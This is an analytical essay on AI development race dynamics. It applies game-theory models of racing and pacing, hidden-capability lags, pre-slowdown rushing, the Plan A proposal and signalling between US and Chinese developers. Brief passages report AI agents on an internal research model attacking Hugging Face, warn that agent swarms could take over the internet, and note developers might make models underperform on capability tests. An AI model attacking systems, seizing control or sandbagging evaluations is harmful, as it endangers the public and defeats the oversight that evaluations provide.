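| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing raises each firm's speed by 1 − g, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that extra growth, racing is worth the risk. Any firm can secure the payoff from racing whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace would last.

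The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up growth in its own profits worth (1 − g)α but escapes the hazard until its rival catches up. Above the cutoff, this short period of safety is worth more than the lost profits, so the leader would slow for a while and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Assurance matters between the cutoffs, where each firm's best choice depends on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. The leader starts on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. Its payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up but the rival keeps racing. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival joins it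 in pacing.

In this example, slowing first is worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join, far below the 75% needed in the version of Carlsmith's example where you always win the race. If the rival doesn't join, the leader can start racing again, having lost only a small lead, whereas Carlsmith's country loses the whole race. A slowdown that developers can try, watch and reverse therefore requires much less trust than one that commits them from the start.

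But a longer lead makes slowing less attractive. If the leader began 0.3 ahead, it would do better to race than to slow at once, even if it were certain that its rival would join. The long wait would cost it too much profit.

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result about leads. In their model, a leader joins a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe is bad enough, and the threshold depends on its chance of losing the race. This example uses their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and two invented assumptions: the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone triples its odds of winning. A state level with its rival pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.2 times as bad as winning would be good. A state with an 80% chance of winning pauses even if it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing.

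The models reach different results because their slowdowns affect the lead differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause doesn't change each state's chance of winning, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to wait until its rival catches up. So a large k (the share of the lead kept) makes today's leader more willing to join a slowdown, but it also does less to deter developers from building the next lead.

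Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress leaves a racer less extra growth to gain, so the same hazard more easily outweighs that gain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out permanent racing.

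They also consider firms that remember past behaviour. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races, so each can credibly threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. This threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. In their main model, that condition gives the same lower cutoff. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other has done.

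### What hidden capabilities do to restraint

AI companies often have models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it affects neither profits nor danger.

Suppose the two firms have been pacing and one secretly moves to full speed. Its rival takes a time L to notice, and by then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but both firms are now at full speed, so the gap never closes. The cheater keeps its higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer lag means a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

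If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. Between these, as long as the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α even far above the threshold, pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than a maximum. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for that maximum. With the profit and discount numbers from their example and a constant hazard above the threshold, it gives:

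| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary. If capabilities stayed hidden for 0.4 of a unit, pacing would hold only at hazards above about 0.83. Cutting the lag to 0.1 would lower that threshold to about 0.61. Shorter lags thus help most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, firms race even if nothing is hidden.

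Monitoring therefore has to cover models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could do this by tracking a company's internal research, and they conclude that firms can benefit from committing to such disclosure. This supports Amodei's decision to begin with embedded evaluators. An outside observer may learn much less. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes.

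Even then, inspectors may miss progress in algorithms, which requires fewer visible resources than a large training run. Carlsmith worries that countries that had successfully limited computing power might keep racing to improve their algorithms in secret, each because it expected the other to do the same.

In the model, better monitoring does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every detection lag. The firms also need a way to switch to restraint together, which an agreed trigger could provide.

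The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It has only two firms, and in work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional firm makes the race riskier. Its firms care only about profits, though Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm a disaster does to everyone else. Safety improves at a rate the firms cannot change, whereas real AI companies do much safety research themselves and could do more during a slowdown.

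The formula also assumes that hidden models are harmless until they are deployed. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An internal model might also help to build its successor. A secret lead would then keep growing after the rival began to respond, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter than the formula gives.

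The model also leaves out preparation. A shorter lag is a different value of L, and nobody in the model has to install the inspectors, change competition law or wait two years for both. The model therefore predicts how two firms might behave once the tools exist, but not while the firms are still expecting them.

### Rivals that would race regardless

Carlsmith warns that the game may be worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that does not believe AI could escape human control may race whatever others do. It may even prefer everyone racing to everyone slowing down. In that case it would refuse even an enforceable agreement to slow down, which both players in a prisoner's dilemma would sign.

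Even a modest chance that a rival will race regardless can keep willing developers from slowing down together. If you put that chance at 30%, you can be at most 70% confident that your rival will hold back. That is less than the 75% required in the first version of Carlsmith's example, but more than enough if you can detect racing and restart with a one-in-four chance of winning. Inspections can't stop such a rival from racing, but they can reveal that it is racing in time for you to respond.

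Fudenberg and Koh examine this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and firms learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm is either rational or a type that never stops. In one example, with time measured in years, racing brings disaster after one year on average, the delay averages two years, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Two rational firms can then both stop immediately in equilibrium if each thinks the other is at least 9% likely to be rational. This threshold is low because racing is so dangerous. But racing forever also remains an equilibrium until that probability reaches about 17%.

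Shortening the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped can make racing more likely before it makes it less likely. Suppose each firm thinks the other is 10% likely to be rational. With the two-year delay, stopping at once is an equilibrium. If the average delay falls to 15 months, stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms race until disaster. Each firm now loses little by continuing until it learns that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Racing forever remains an equilibrium until the delay falls below about ten months, when a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

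Partial improvements in monitoring could backfire if each developer can wait for another to slow first. A binding trigger that stopped everyone on the same day would rule out waiting, but voluntary promises to slow once others verifiably do, like the one Anthropic made in June, would not.

A leading developer can also take more risk in trusting its rivals if a rival that races would gain little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models, reuse proven methods and buy similar training data. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less new work to follow, so they would catch up by less than their current pace suggests. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated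 research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. If its estimate is right, American companies could slow together for a time without first being sure that China would too.

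## The view that readiness provokes acceleration

Developers who expect a limit can do what it will forbid before it takes effect. A company that thinks it may have to stop in two years can use those two years to train its largest models, buy chips and pull ahead. Firms in some other industries have accelerated pre-emptively in this way before new limits.

The inequality used earlier to argue for deterrence also shows when hurrying is worthwhile. In the original example, a slowdown left the lead with a quarter of its value (k = 0.25). The result is different if every developer freezes where it is. A company that is six months ahead would normally have the best model on the market for six months. If a three-month freeze interrupts that period, the company has the best model for nine months, and k is 1.5 if each month earns the same amount. That figure applies to a lead valued for the sales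 it brings, but not to one valued for the warning it gives, because the warning can shrink during a pause.

With the other numbers unchanged (B = 10, F = 2, w = 0.5), the expected gain from racing now rises with readiness:

| Chance that the capability works (r) | Expected gain if k = 0.25 | Expected gain if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.53 | 10.15 |
| 0.4 | 8.10 | 10.60 |
| 0.8 | 6.20 | 11.20 |

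The same improvement in the tools that earlier cut the gain from racing from about 9.5 to 6.2 here raises it from about 10.2 to 11.2. A developer facing a cost of 7 would have raced anyway, but it can now justify spending more. For example, a crash programme costing 10.5 loses money when r is 0.1 but makes money once r passes one third.

Accidents also have the opposite effect on incentives here. A developer whose haste makes a slowdown more likely hurts itself if the slowdown destroys leads. In this case, though, a slowdown leaves the leader 3 better off, because its lead gains 5 in value and it loses 2 to penalties and idle assets. If haste raises w from 0.5 to 0.8 while r is 0.8, the expected gain rises to about 11.9. A developer that is ahead therefore has a reason to want the trigger to come soon.

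### Four ways to hurry

The simplest way to hurry is to finish a large training run before the slowdown starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run is worth $3 billion if completed and nothing if interrupted. It would take six months, or four if the company spent an extra $600 million on chips. Hurrying pays if the chance that a slowdown starts in the two months saved is above 20%. If the government has announced a start in month five, the chance is close to 100%. If a slowdown is certain within two years but equally likely to start in any month, the chance is only about 8%, and the company is better off keeping to its schedule. A firm date can therefore cause more of a rush than a vague expectation, even if a slowdown is equally likely in both cases.

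Developers can also raise the baseline. If a treaty lets each company use 10% more compute than it had on the day of signing, every chip installed the day before entitles its owner to 1.1 chips' worth of compute afterwards. A company that had held back out of caution would get a smaller allowance for as long as the treaty lasted. This rule would fail one of the tests for preparatory policies in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

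Hoarding works differently, because it may add nothing to capability before the limit. Developers hoard to have scarce inputs during the limit or at the restart. The 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a yearly quota on AI chip production would raise the price of compute. Chips bought earlier would then be worth more, so buyers would have a reason to stock up as soon as a quota looked likely. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have amassed large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which will help them through the latest American restrictions. But those restrictions affect only one side, and stored chips are less useful to a company if a slowdown also limits what it can do with them.

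A developer might also hoard researchers, paying them to stay through a slowdown so that it can restart quickly and its rivals can't hire them. This would be harder than hoarding chips, because some researchers would leave rather than wait.

The remaining reason to hurry is to build a lead for the slowdown to protect, which is the case with k above 1. A larger lead is always safer, so this reason has no natural stopping point. Amodei wrote in September that democracies' lead over authoritarian rivals would limit pacing among their own companies, and that keeping that lead as large as possible was a key part of pacing. He stresses restrictions on chips and on the copying of models, which slow the rival and need not speed up anyone at home.

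Others draw a broader conclusion from the same premise. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her the US should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She lists faster American progress, including through recursive self-improvement, among the obvious ways to widen the gap. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed. If she is right, a government could justify years of acceleration as preparation for a slowdown that it keeps postponing.

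Writers on AI who argue that developers would speed up before a slowdown have mostly done so in general terms or about a related problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that developers confident that a treaty will lapse could spend its final months preparing "for increased development efforts". In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that during a pause, a party that fears a rival's secret sprint is "tempted to do it first to avoid being crushed". These arguments are based on incentives rather than observed cases of developers rushing.

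### Why the leader and the follower may want different things

A freeze can prolong one company's lead over its rival. The leader gains most if the freeze begins while the gap is wide, so it may race to widen the gap and then support an early start. The follower gains by closing the gap before the freeze begins. If it is six months behind and the freeze is three months away, it probably can't catch up, so its best move may be to delay the talks or the inspections. If the freeze is two years away, both companies may spend heavily, the follower to catch up in time and the leader to stay ahead.

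A slowdown that caps AI capabilities at a fixed level near the leader's, and lets the follower catch up later, gives the leader little to gain by going faster. But if the designers promise to set the cap at the level of the best system on the day the slowdown begins, the leader can raise the cap by racing.

| What the slowdown does | Leader beforehand | Follower beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes everyone at their current level | Widens the gap, then wants an early start | Tries to close the gap, or delays the start |
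| Sets a fixed ceiling near the leader's level | Gains little from speed, and may oppose the deal | Can wait and catch up later |
| Makes everyone share their research | Loses much of its lead, so may try to win outright first | Wants an early start |

The same tools could therefore restrain one developer and hurry another.

### How much of the American lead would last

The argument for getting ahead first rests on the assumption that a slowdown would use up the lead. ChinaTalk's analysis of December 2026 tests this for the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured from public release. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar estimate to Epoch's,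 six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could grow to nine months as the US tightens controls.

ChinaTalk uses figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to work out how far behind China would be on its own. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese companies, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks other ways of following add a little more, and so arrives at its figure of 13 to 14 months.

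ChinaTalk expects part of the American lead to survive limits on compute, partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a large cut shrinks the lead less than one might expect. For example, a 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same number of months, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about a quarter of their 13-month lead, or a little over three months.

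If American companies kept building but held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The gap between them might stay the same or even widen. But a delay in releases isn't a slowdown in the sense used here.

These estimates make k = 1.5 less plausible for countries when only one of them slows. If limits on compute cut the American lead from seven months to four, and its value fell in proportion, k would be about 0.57. Better tools would then lower the expected gain from racing, from about 9.7 to 7.5 in the running example. A value above 1 is more plausible between companies that freeze together, because the best model stays best and keeps selling. The estimates also weaken the case for getting ahead first, since there is less need to extend a lead beforehand if most of it would survive a slowdown. Officials who think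 like David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, may not find the estimates persuasive. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts".

### Plan A and the years before the pause

The most detailed public plan for a slowdown puts years between the agreement and the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a scenario called Plan A. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement, *AI 2040*. According to Gan, the scenario has the United States and China agree in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

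Plan A restricts developers from the start, so they don't have until 2035 to race freely. Six unrestricted years would be long enough for a very large rush. hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that each country first declares its compute and the whole world stops new training runs. Training resumes only after long negotiations, under a joint system of regulation. From then on, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, companies train their models in data centres that both governments can audit. Both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. A company that rushes to the ceiling has to wait until it is raised.

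Plan A also reduces the gain from getting ahead under the ceiling. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms, so rivals can quickly copy an improvement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, predicts that this will remove most of the competitive profit from inventing better models. In the inequality, B is small from the start. The essay concedes that some researchers would still push ahead because they enjoy the work.

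Compute is the exception, because Plan A deliberately lets it grow. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world's stock of compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. The planners want the extra compute so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods, and because inspectors can monitor buildings more easily than ideas. But a developer that broke away in 2033 could advance much faster than one that had never signed, leaving others less time to respond. Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. That would leave less compute to hoard, but he admits that it might produce models whose reasoning is harder to read and that software leaks more easily to secret projects.

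The weakest point is the period before 2029. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for monitoring the data centres would take a year or two to prepare. If governments began that work only once they were serious about a deal, developers would have at least that much warning of one. A party that expected inspectors to count its chips could hide some first. The planners think the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

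Developers would also have a reason to acquire more chips before a deal. Plan A sets aside reserves of chips for each side to use if the deal collapses, in proportion to what each held beforehand. Davidson gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the total stock were 100 units and China added 8 before the count, its share would rise from 8% to almost 15%. If the United States added the 8 units instead, its share would rise only from 80% to about 81.5%. Each extra chip would therefore increase China's share by much more. The reserves may well be needed, since one of Davidson's co-authors on the plan thinks a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years.

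The leader faces a different temptation because Plan A would erode its advantage in both chips and algorithms, which is one reason Astral Codex Ten thinks China might agree. Plan A expects "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies. A leader that foresaw the agreement would gain little by building an ordinary lead for 2029, but it might try to win outright before then or block the talks.

### What could prevent a rush, and at what price

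If a party might buy chips to get a larger allowance under a future limit, the limit could use a baseline from an earlier date. A government could announce in 2026 that any future limit would be based on the compute each developer had on 1 January of that year. Chips bought after that date would then earn no extra allowance. Plan A proposes tracing chips through the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, and dated sales records might also help show how much compute each developer had on the earlier date. But someone has to choose the date before the parties expect it. A country or company that has added compute since then for ordinary reasons will object, and a new company with a baseline of zero will need an exemption that others may try to exploit.

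Tying the trigger to capability instead of a date removes the deadline that makes a company rush a training run, because the company's own progress may start the slowdown. But according to *The Closing Window* (2026), nobody yet knows how to predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off catastrophically dangerous development by itself. A government that waits for researchers to solve these problems could lose its chance to act. Developers also have reasons to manipulate the test. One that would suffer in a slowdown has a reason to make its model do badly, while a leader whose position the slowdown would protect has a reason to trigger it.

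Short notice leaves developers little time to finish a run or buy chips. If a slowdown can begin within a week of the decision, the company in the earlier example can't save its run by spending another $600 million. It loses the $3 billion, possibly because of a false alarm. But developers will see governments preparing for a slowdown years beforehand, by changing the law and installing inspectors, and they can start hurrying then.

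Limits that apply from the day of agreement, as in Plan A, prevent a rush between signing and the main pause. They need monitoring that works on that day, and the easiest rules to check are often the crudest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several such rules. If all compute must serve customers, inspectors need only confirm that no chips are training or improving models. If companies may move compute freed by the limits to safety research, inspectors must also confirm that the work is safety research. A third rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities, but enforcing it depends on classifying every use correctly.

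A crude rule could greatly reduce the benefit of a slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50% after ten years of harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one co-author's guesses, but that co-author supports slowing down and still thinks a slowdown begun too early or run badly could do more harm than good. Immediate limits also shift the rush to the negotiation period, unless the parties combine them with a baseline from an earlier date.

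Exit rules matter because a developer may hoard for the restart as well as for the start. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but everyone then knows when to be ready. Finke's main alternative is to relax the limit when experts judge that the risks have fallen, which leaves developers with no certain date to prepare for. However, governments may disagree with the experts or resent leaving the decision to them, and companies will work to meet the condition whether or not it makes AI safer. He recommends combining the two approaches, with a new organisation using a fixed period to work out the conditions for resuming. He also envisages raising the compute limit in steps, so that a hoarder would gain less on the first day.

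Members would keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, about the time the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so that members could respond before an outsider built one and overtook them. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, which makes leaving a poor way to restart the race. A shorter notice period protects members against outsiders but gives them less time to deal with a member that is leaving.

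Plan A tries to stop countries from rushing to leave the deal by threatening to destroy most of the compute built under it. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so each country could reach its rival's. If the deal collapsed, both countries would be left with their reserves. By Davidson's figures, a collapse in 2040 would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute from about 2:1 to 10:1. China would therefore have a strong reason to preserve the deal, but the United States might come to prefer its collapse. Equal reserves would remove that advantage, though the leading country might then refuse to sign.

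## What preparation signals to rivals

Rivals can see many of the preparations for a slowdown long before any limit applies, and the conclusions they draw give them reasons to change their behavior. If a company invites inspectors into its offices, a competitor may decide that the company is serious about holding back, that it is frightened by its own systems, or that it will soon be easy to overtake.

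### What makes a signal believable

An act reveals someone's intentions only if a person with different intentions would have to give up more to do it. Economists call such an act a "costly signal", and they use "cheap talk" for statements that anyone could make.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains $100 million if its rivals believe it will hold back, because they then feel less pressure to race against it. Signing a public letter costs the company $1 million in staff time and awkward questions, whether or not it plans to hold back. Both sincere companies and those secretly planning to race will sign, so a signature doesn't help rivals tell them apart.

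Suppose admitting outside evaluators costs any company $20 million in lost time and secrecy, and earning rivals' trust is worth about $100 million. A company with a hidden training run would lose another $300 million if the evaluators found it. If they have a 60% chance of finding it, admitting them would cost that company $200 million on average. It would refuse, so rivals could trust a company that let evaluators in. If the chance is only 10%, the average cost falls to $50 million, and the company with the hidden run would let them in too. Rivals can therefore tell a sincere company from a racing one by whether it admits evaluators only if the chance of finding a hidden run is above about 27%.

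A weaker signal can still change a rival's decision if that rival is already close to holding back. In the version of Carlsmith's example with even chances of winning, a country holds back once it is 59% sure that its rival is sincere. Suppose it starts at 50% and knows that sincere rivals admit evaluators twice as often as racers do. If its rival admits evaluators, its confidence rises to 67%, so it holds back.

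The main preparations differ in how much they would cost a developer that secretly meant to race:

| Preparation | Cost to a developer that will hold back | Extra cost to one that will race | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Almost none | Almost none | Very little |
| Evaluators in the laboratory | Staff time and some secrecy | The risk that they find hidden work | A fair amount, if they can look where they like |
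| Disclosed compute | Rivals learn its strength | The risk that somebody finds undeclared chips | Little, unless somebody can check the figures |
| Binding promise to slow if others do | Little, since its rivals slow too | The lead it hoped to win | A lot, if the others are likely to slow |

A binding promise to slow if rivals do can be weak evidence that a company is willing to slow, because a company that thinks its rivals never will can sign without expecting to have to keep its word. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow if others verifiably did was even weaker evidence, because no court or regulator could hold the company to it.

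Disclosing compute can also backfire. Roussel and colleagues suspect, based on earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that a pause is easier to sustain when each side is unsure how far ahead or behind it is. A country that learns it is nearly level with its rival may decide that it is worth trying to race ahead.

If the law required every company to admit evaluators, companies that intended to race would have to admit them too, so admitting them would no longer reveal a company's intentions. But rivals could still learn from the evaluators' reports what each company was doing, which is more useful.

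By this test, most of the early support for Amodei's September essay was a weak signal. Musk's reply was three words long and named no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Altman's reply was a stronger signal because he agreed to admit evaluators. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, notes that the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's plan within 48 hours but that none named a rate of progress.

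### What a rival might conclude

Even a believable signal can have several meanings. The same preparation may suggest any of the following to a rival:

| What the rival concludes about the preparer | What the rival may then do |
|---|---|
| It will soon slow and can be overtaken | Sprint, or build up quietly and wait |
| It is afraid of its own systems | Test its own systems harder, or try to get whatever caused the fear |
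| It wants rules that protect incumbents | Oppose the rules and find suppliers that the preparer can't cut off |
| It will match restraint with restraint | Hold back and ask for a way to check |

Some companies may already have acted out of suspicion of incumbents. Sinha writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) called the president and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later.

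Anthropic has made it harder for rivals to conclude that it is about to fall behind. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Rejecting a full pause may discourage a rival from speeding up, but it also leaves less restraint for the rival to match.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

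The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues shows when a leader's restraint would tempt the country behind it. Each state makes a single choice, and four parameters determine which option is better for it:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. A larger gap gives the leader a better chance of winning if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
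- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. This risk applies only if the winner raced, and a catastrophe hurts both states.

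The four possible outcomes depend on how each state would respond to the other. Both pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is a stag hunt, so each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's pause is its best chance to get ahead.

The boundaries between these outcomes follow from two thresholds. Let x be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by m = e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and 2.1 when σ is 0.2. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

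C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − 1/m) × x − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (m − 1) × x − 1

Both thresholds rise with x, so a state that is further behind has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The formulas give these values of C for two level rivals, and for a leader whose gap gives it a 90% chance of winning at σ = 0.1 (75% at σ = 0.2):

| Setting | Level rivals always race below | Level rivals always pause above | With a clear leader, it pauses and the laggard sprints between |
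|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.0 and 3.7 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.4 and 2.3 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 and 1.6 |

In the first row, two evenly matched rivals are in Trust when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, so better evidence about each other's intentions could move them from racing to pausing. With a clear leader and C at 2, the laggard sprints even if it knows the leader is sincere, and convincing such a rival that the leader will slow down makes matters worse. If the leader waits, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, and the laggard doesn't fear catastrophe enough to give up that gain.

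A smaller advantage for the winner lowers every threshold because the loser has less to fear. More uncertainty about superintelligence also lowers them, because racing then improves a state's chances by less. The laggard sprints over a narrower range of fear, about 1 instead of 2.7.

The model has no signals, since both states know the same facts and attach the same cost to catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. But a signal can be treated as a change in a rival's estimates, and one warning may raise one estimate while lowering another. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His warning could make another government more afraid of losing control, which raises C. It could also convince that government that superintelligence is within reach, which lowers σ. For evenly matched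 rivals in the table, halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the fear needed to sustain a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British, though, and the fear that matters in Subversion is the laggard's. There is a little evidence from China, where the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

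### How Washington and Beijing read the proposals

President Trump treated Amodei's essay as part of a threat to the American lead. Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* quotes a post in which he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reports that he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

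Trump meant his question as a reason for suspicion, but it could also be an argument for the companies' sincerity, because few signals cost a company more than asking for rules that would ruin it. Sinha replies to Trump that the companies may not expect to suffer, citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit.

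David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and doubted that their motives were purely altruistic. In effect, he was asking them to prove their sincerity by slowing down. But refusing to slow down alone does not show that a company is insincere, because in a stag hunt, a company that wanted to slow down would also refuse if it did not trust its rivals to do the same.

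Sinha points out that Trump's phrase "whoever wins AI, wins" puts the winner's advantage at its maximum, as does Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China led. In the model, that value leaves the least room for an agreement. A Chinese official who took these statements literally would expect the United States to race, whatever its companies had signed.

China's Foreign Ministry avoided the question of whether to slow down. Asked about Amodei's essay, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. He spoke ten days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, with AI expected to be on the agenda.

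State media were blunter. The Global Times editorial *Targeting China’s AI* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, widen the technological gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. Three days later, the same newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts said that the American companies calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow, but that "no company will actually slow down".

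These comments are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. A government that found Amodei's offer attractive would still have reason to denounce the chip restrictions that came with it, and a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote. But if Ma's view is common, the danger of Subversion is smaller than it looks, because a rival that doesn't believe you will slow down sees no special opportunity to overtake you, though it also sees no restraint to reciprocate.

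### Whether incumbents are protecting themselves

Some American critics reached a similar conclusion about motive without appealing to geopolitics. Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, whereas Altman said OpenAI would wait until the following year to sell shares while it focused on safety. Delaying a share sale can be costly, but a company might also delay because it expects a better price later.

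Karpf also doubts that invited evaluators provide much oversight. He writes that banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that without such a requirement evaluators would come to depend on the company they watch. If he is right, evaluators could be too unlikely to find hidden work for their presence to distinguish a sincere company from one that is racing.

The second essay drew a sharper version of the complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He said that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep new competitors out. He also objected that Amodei, who had thought hard about how to control AI, had given no thought to how to control the officials with the power to shut it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him.

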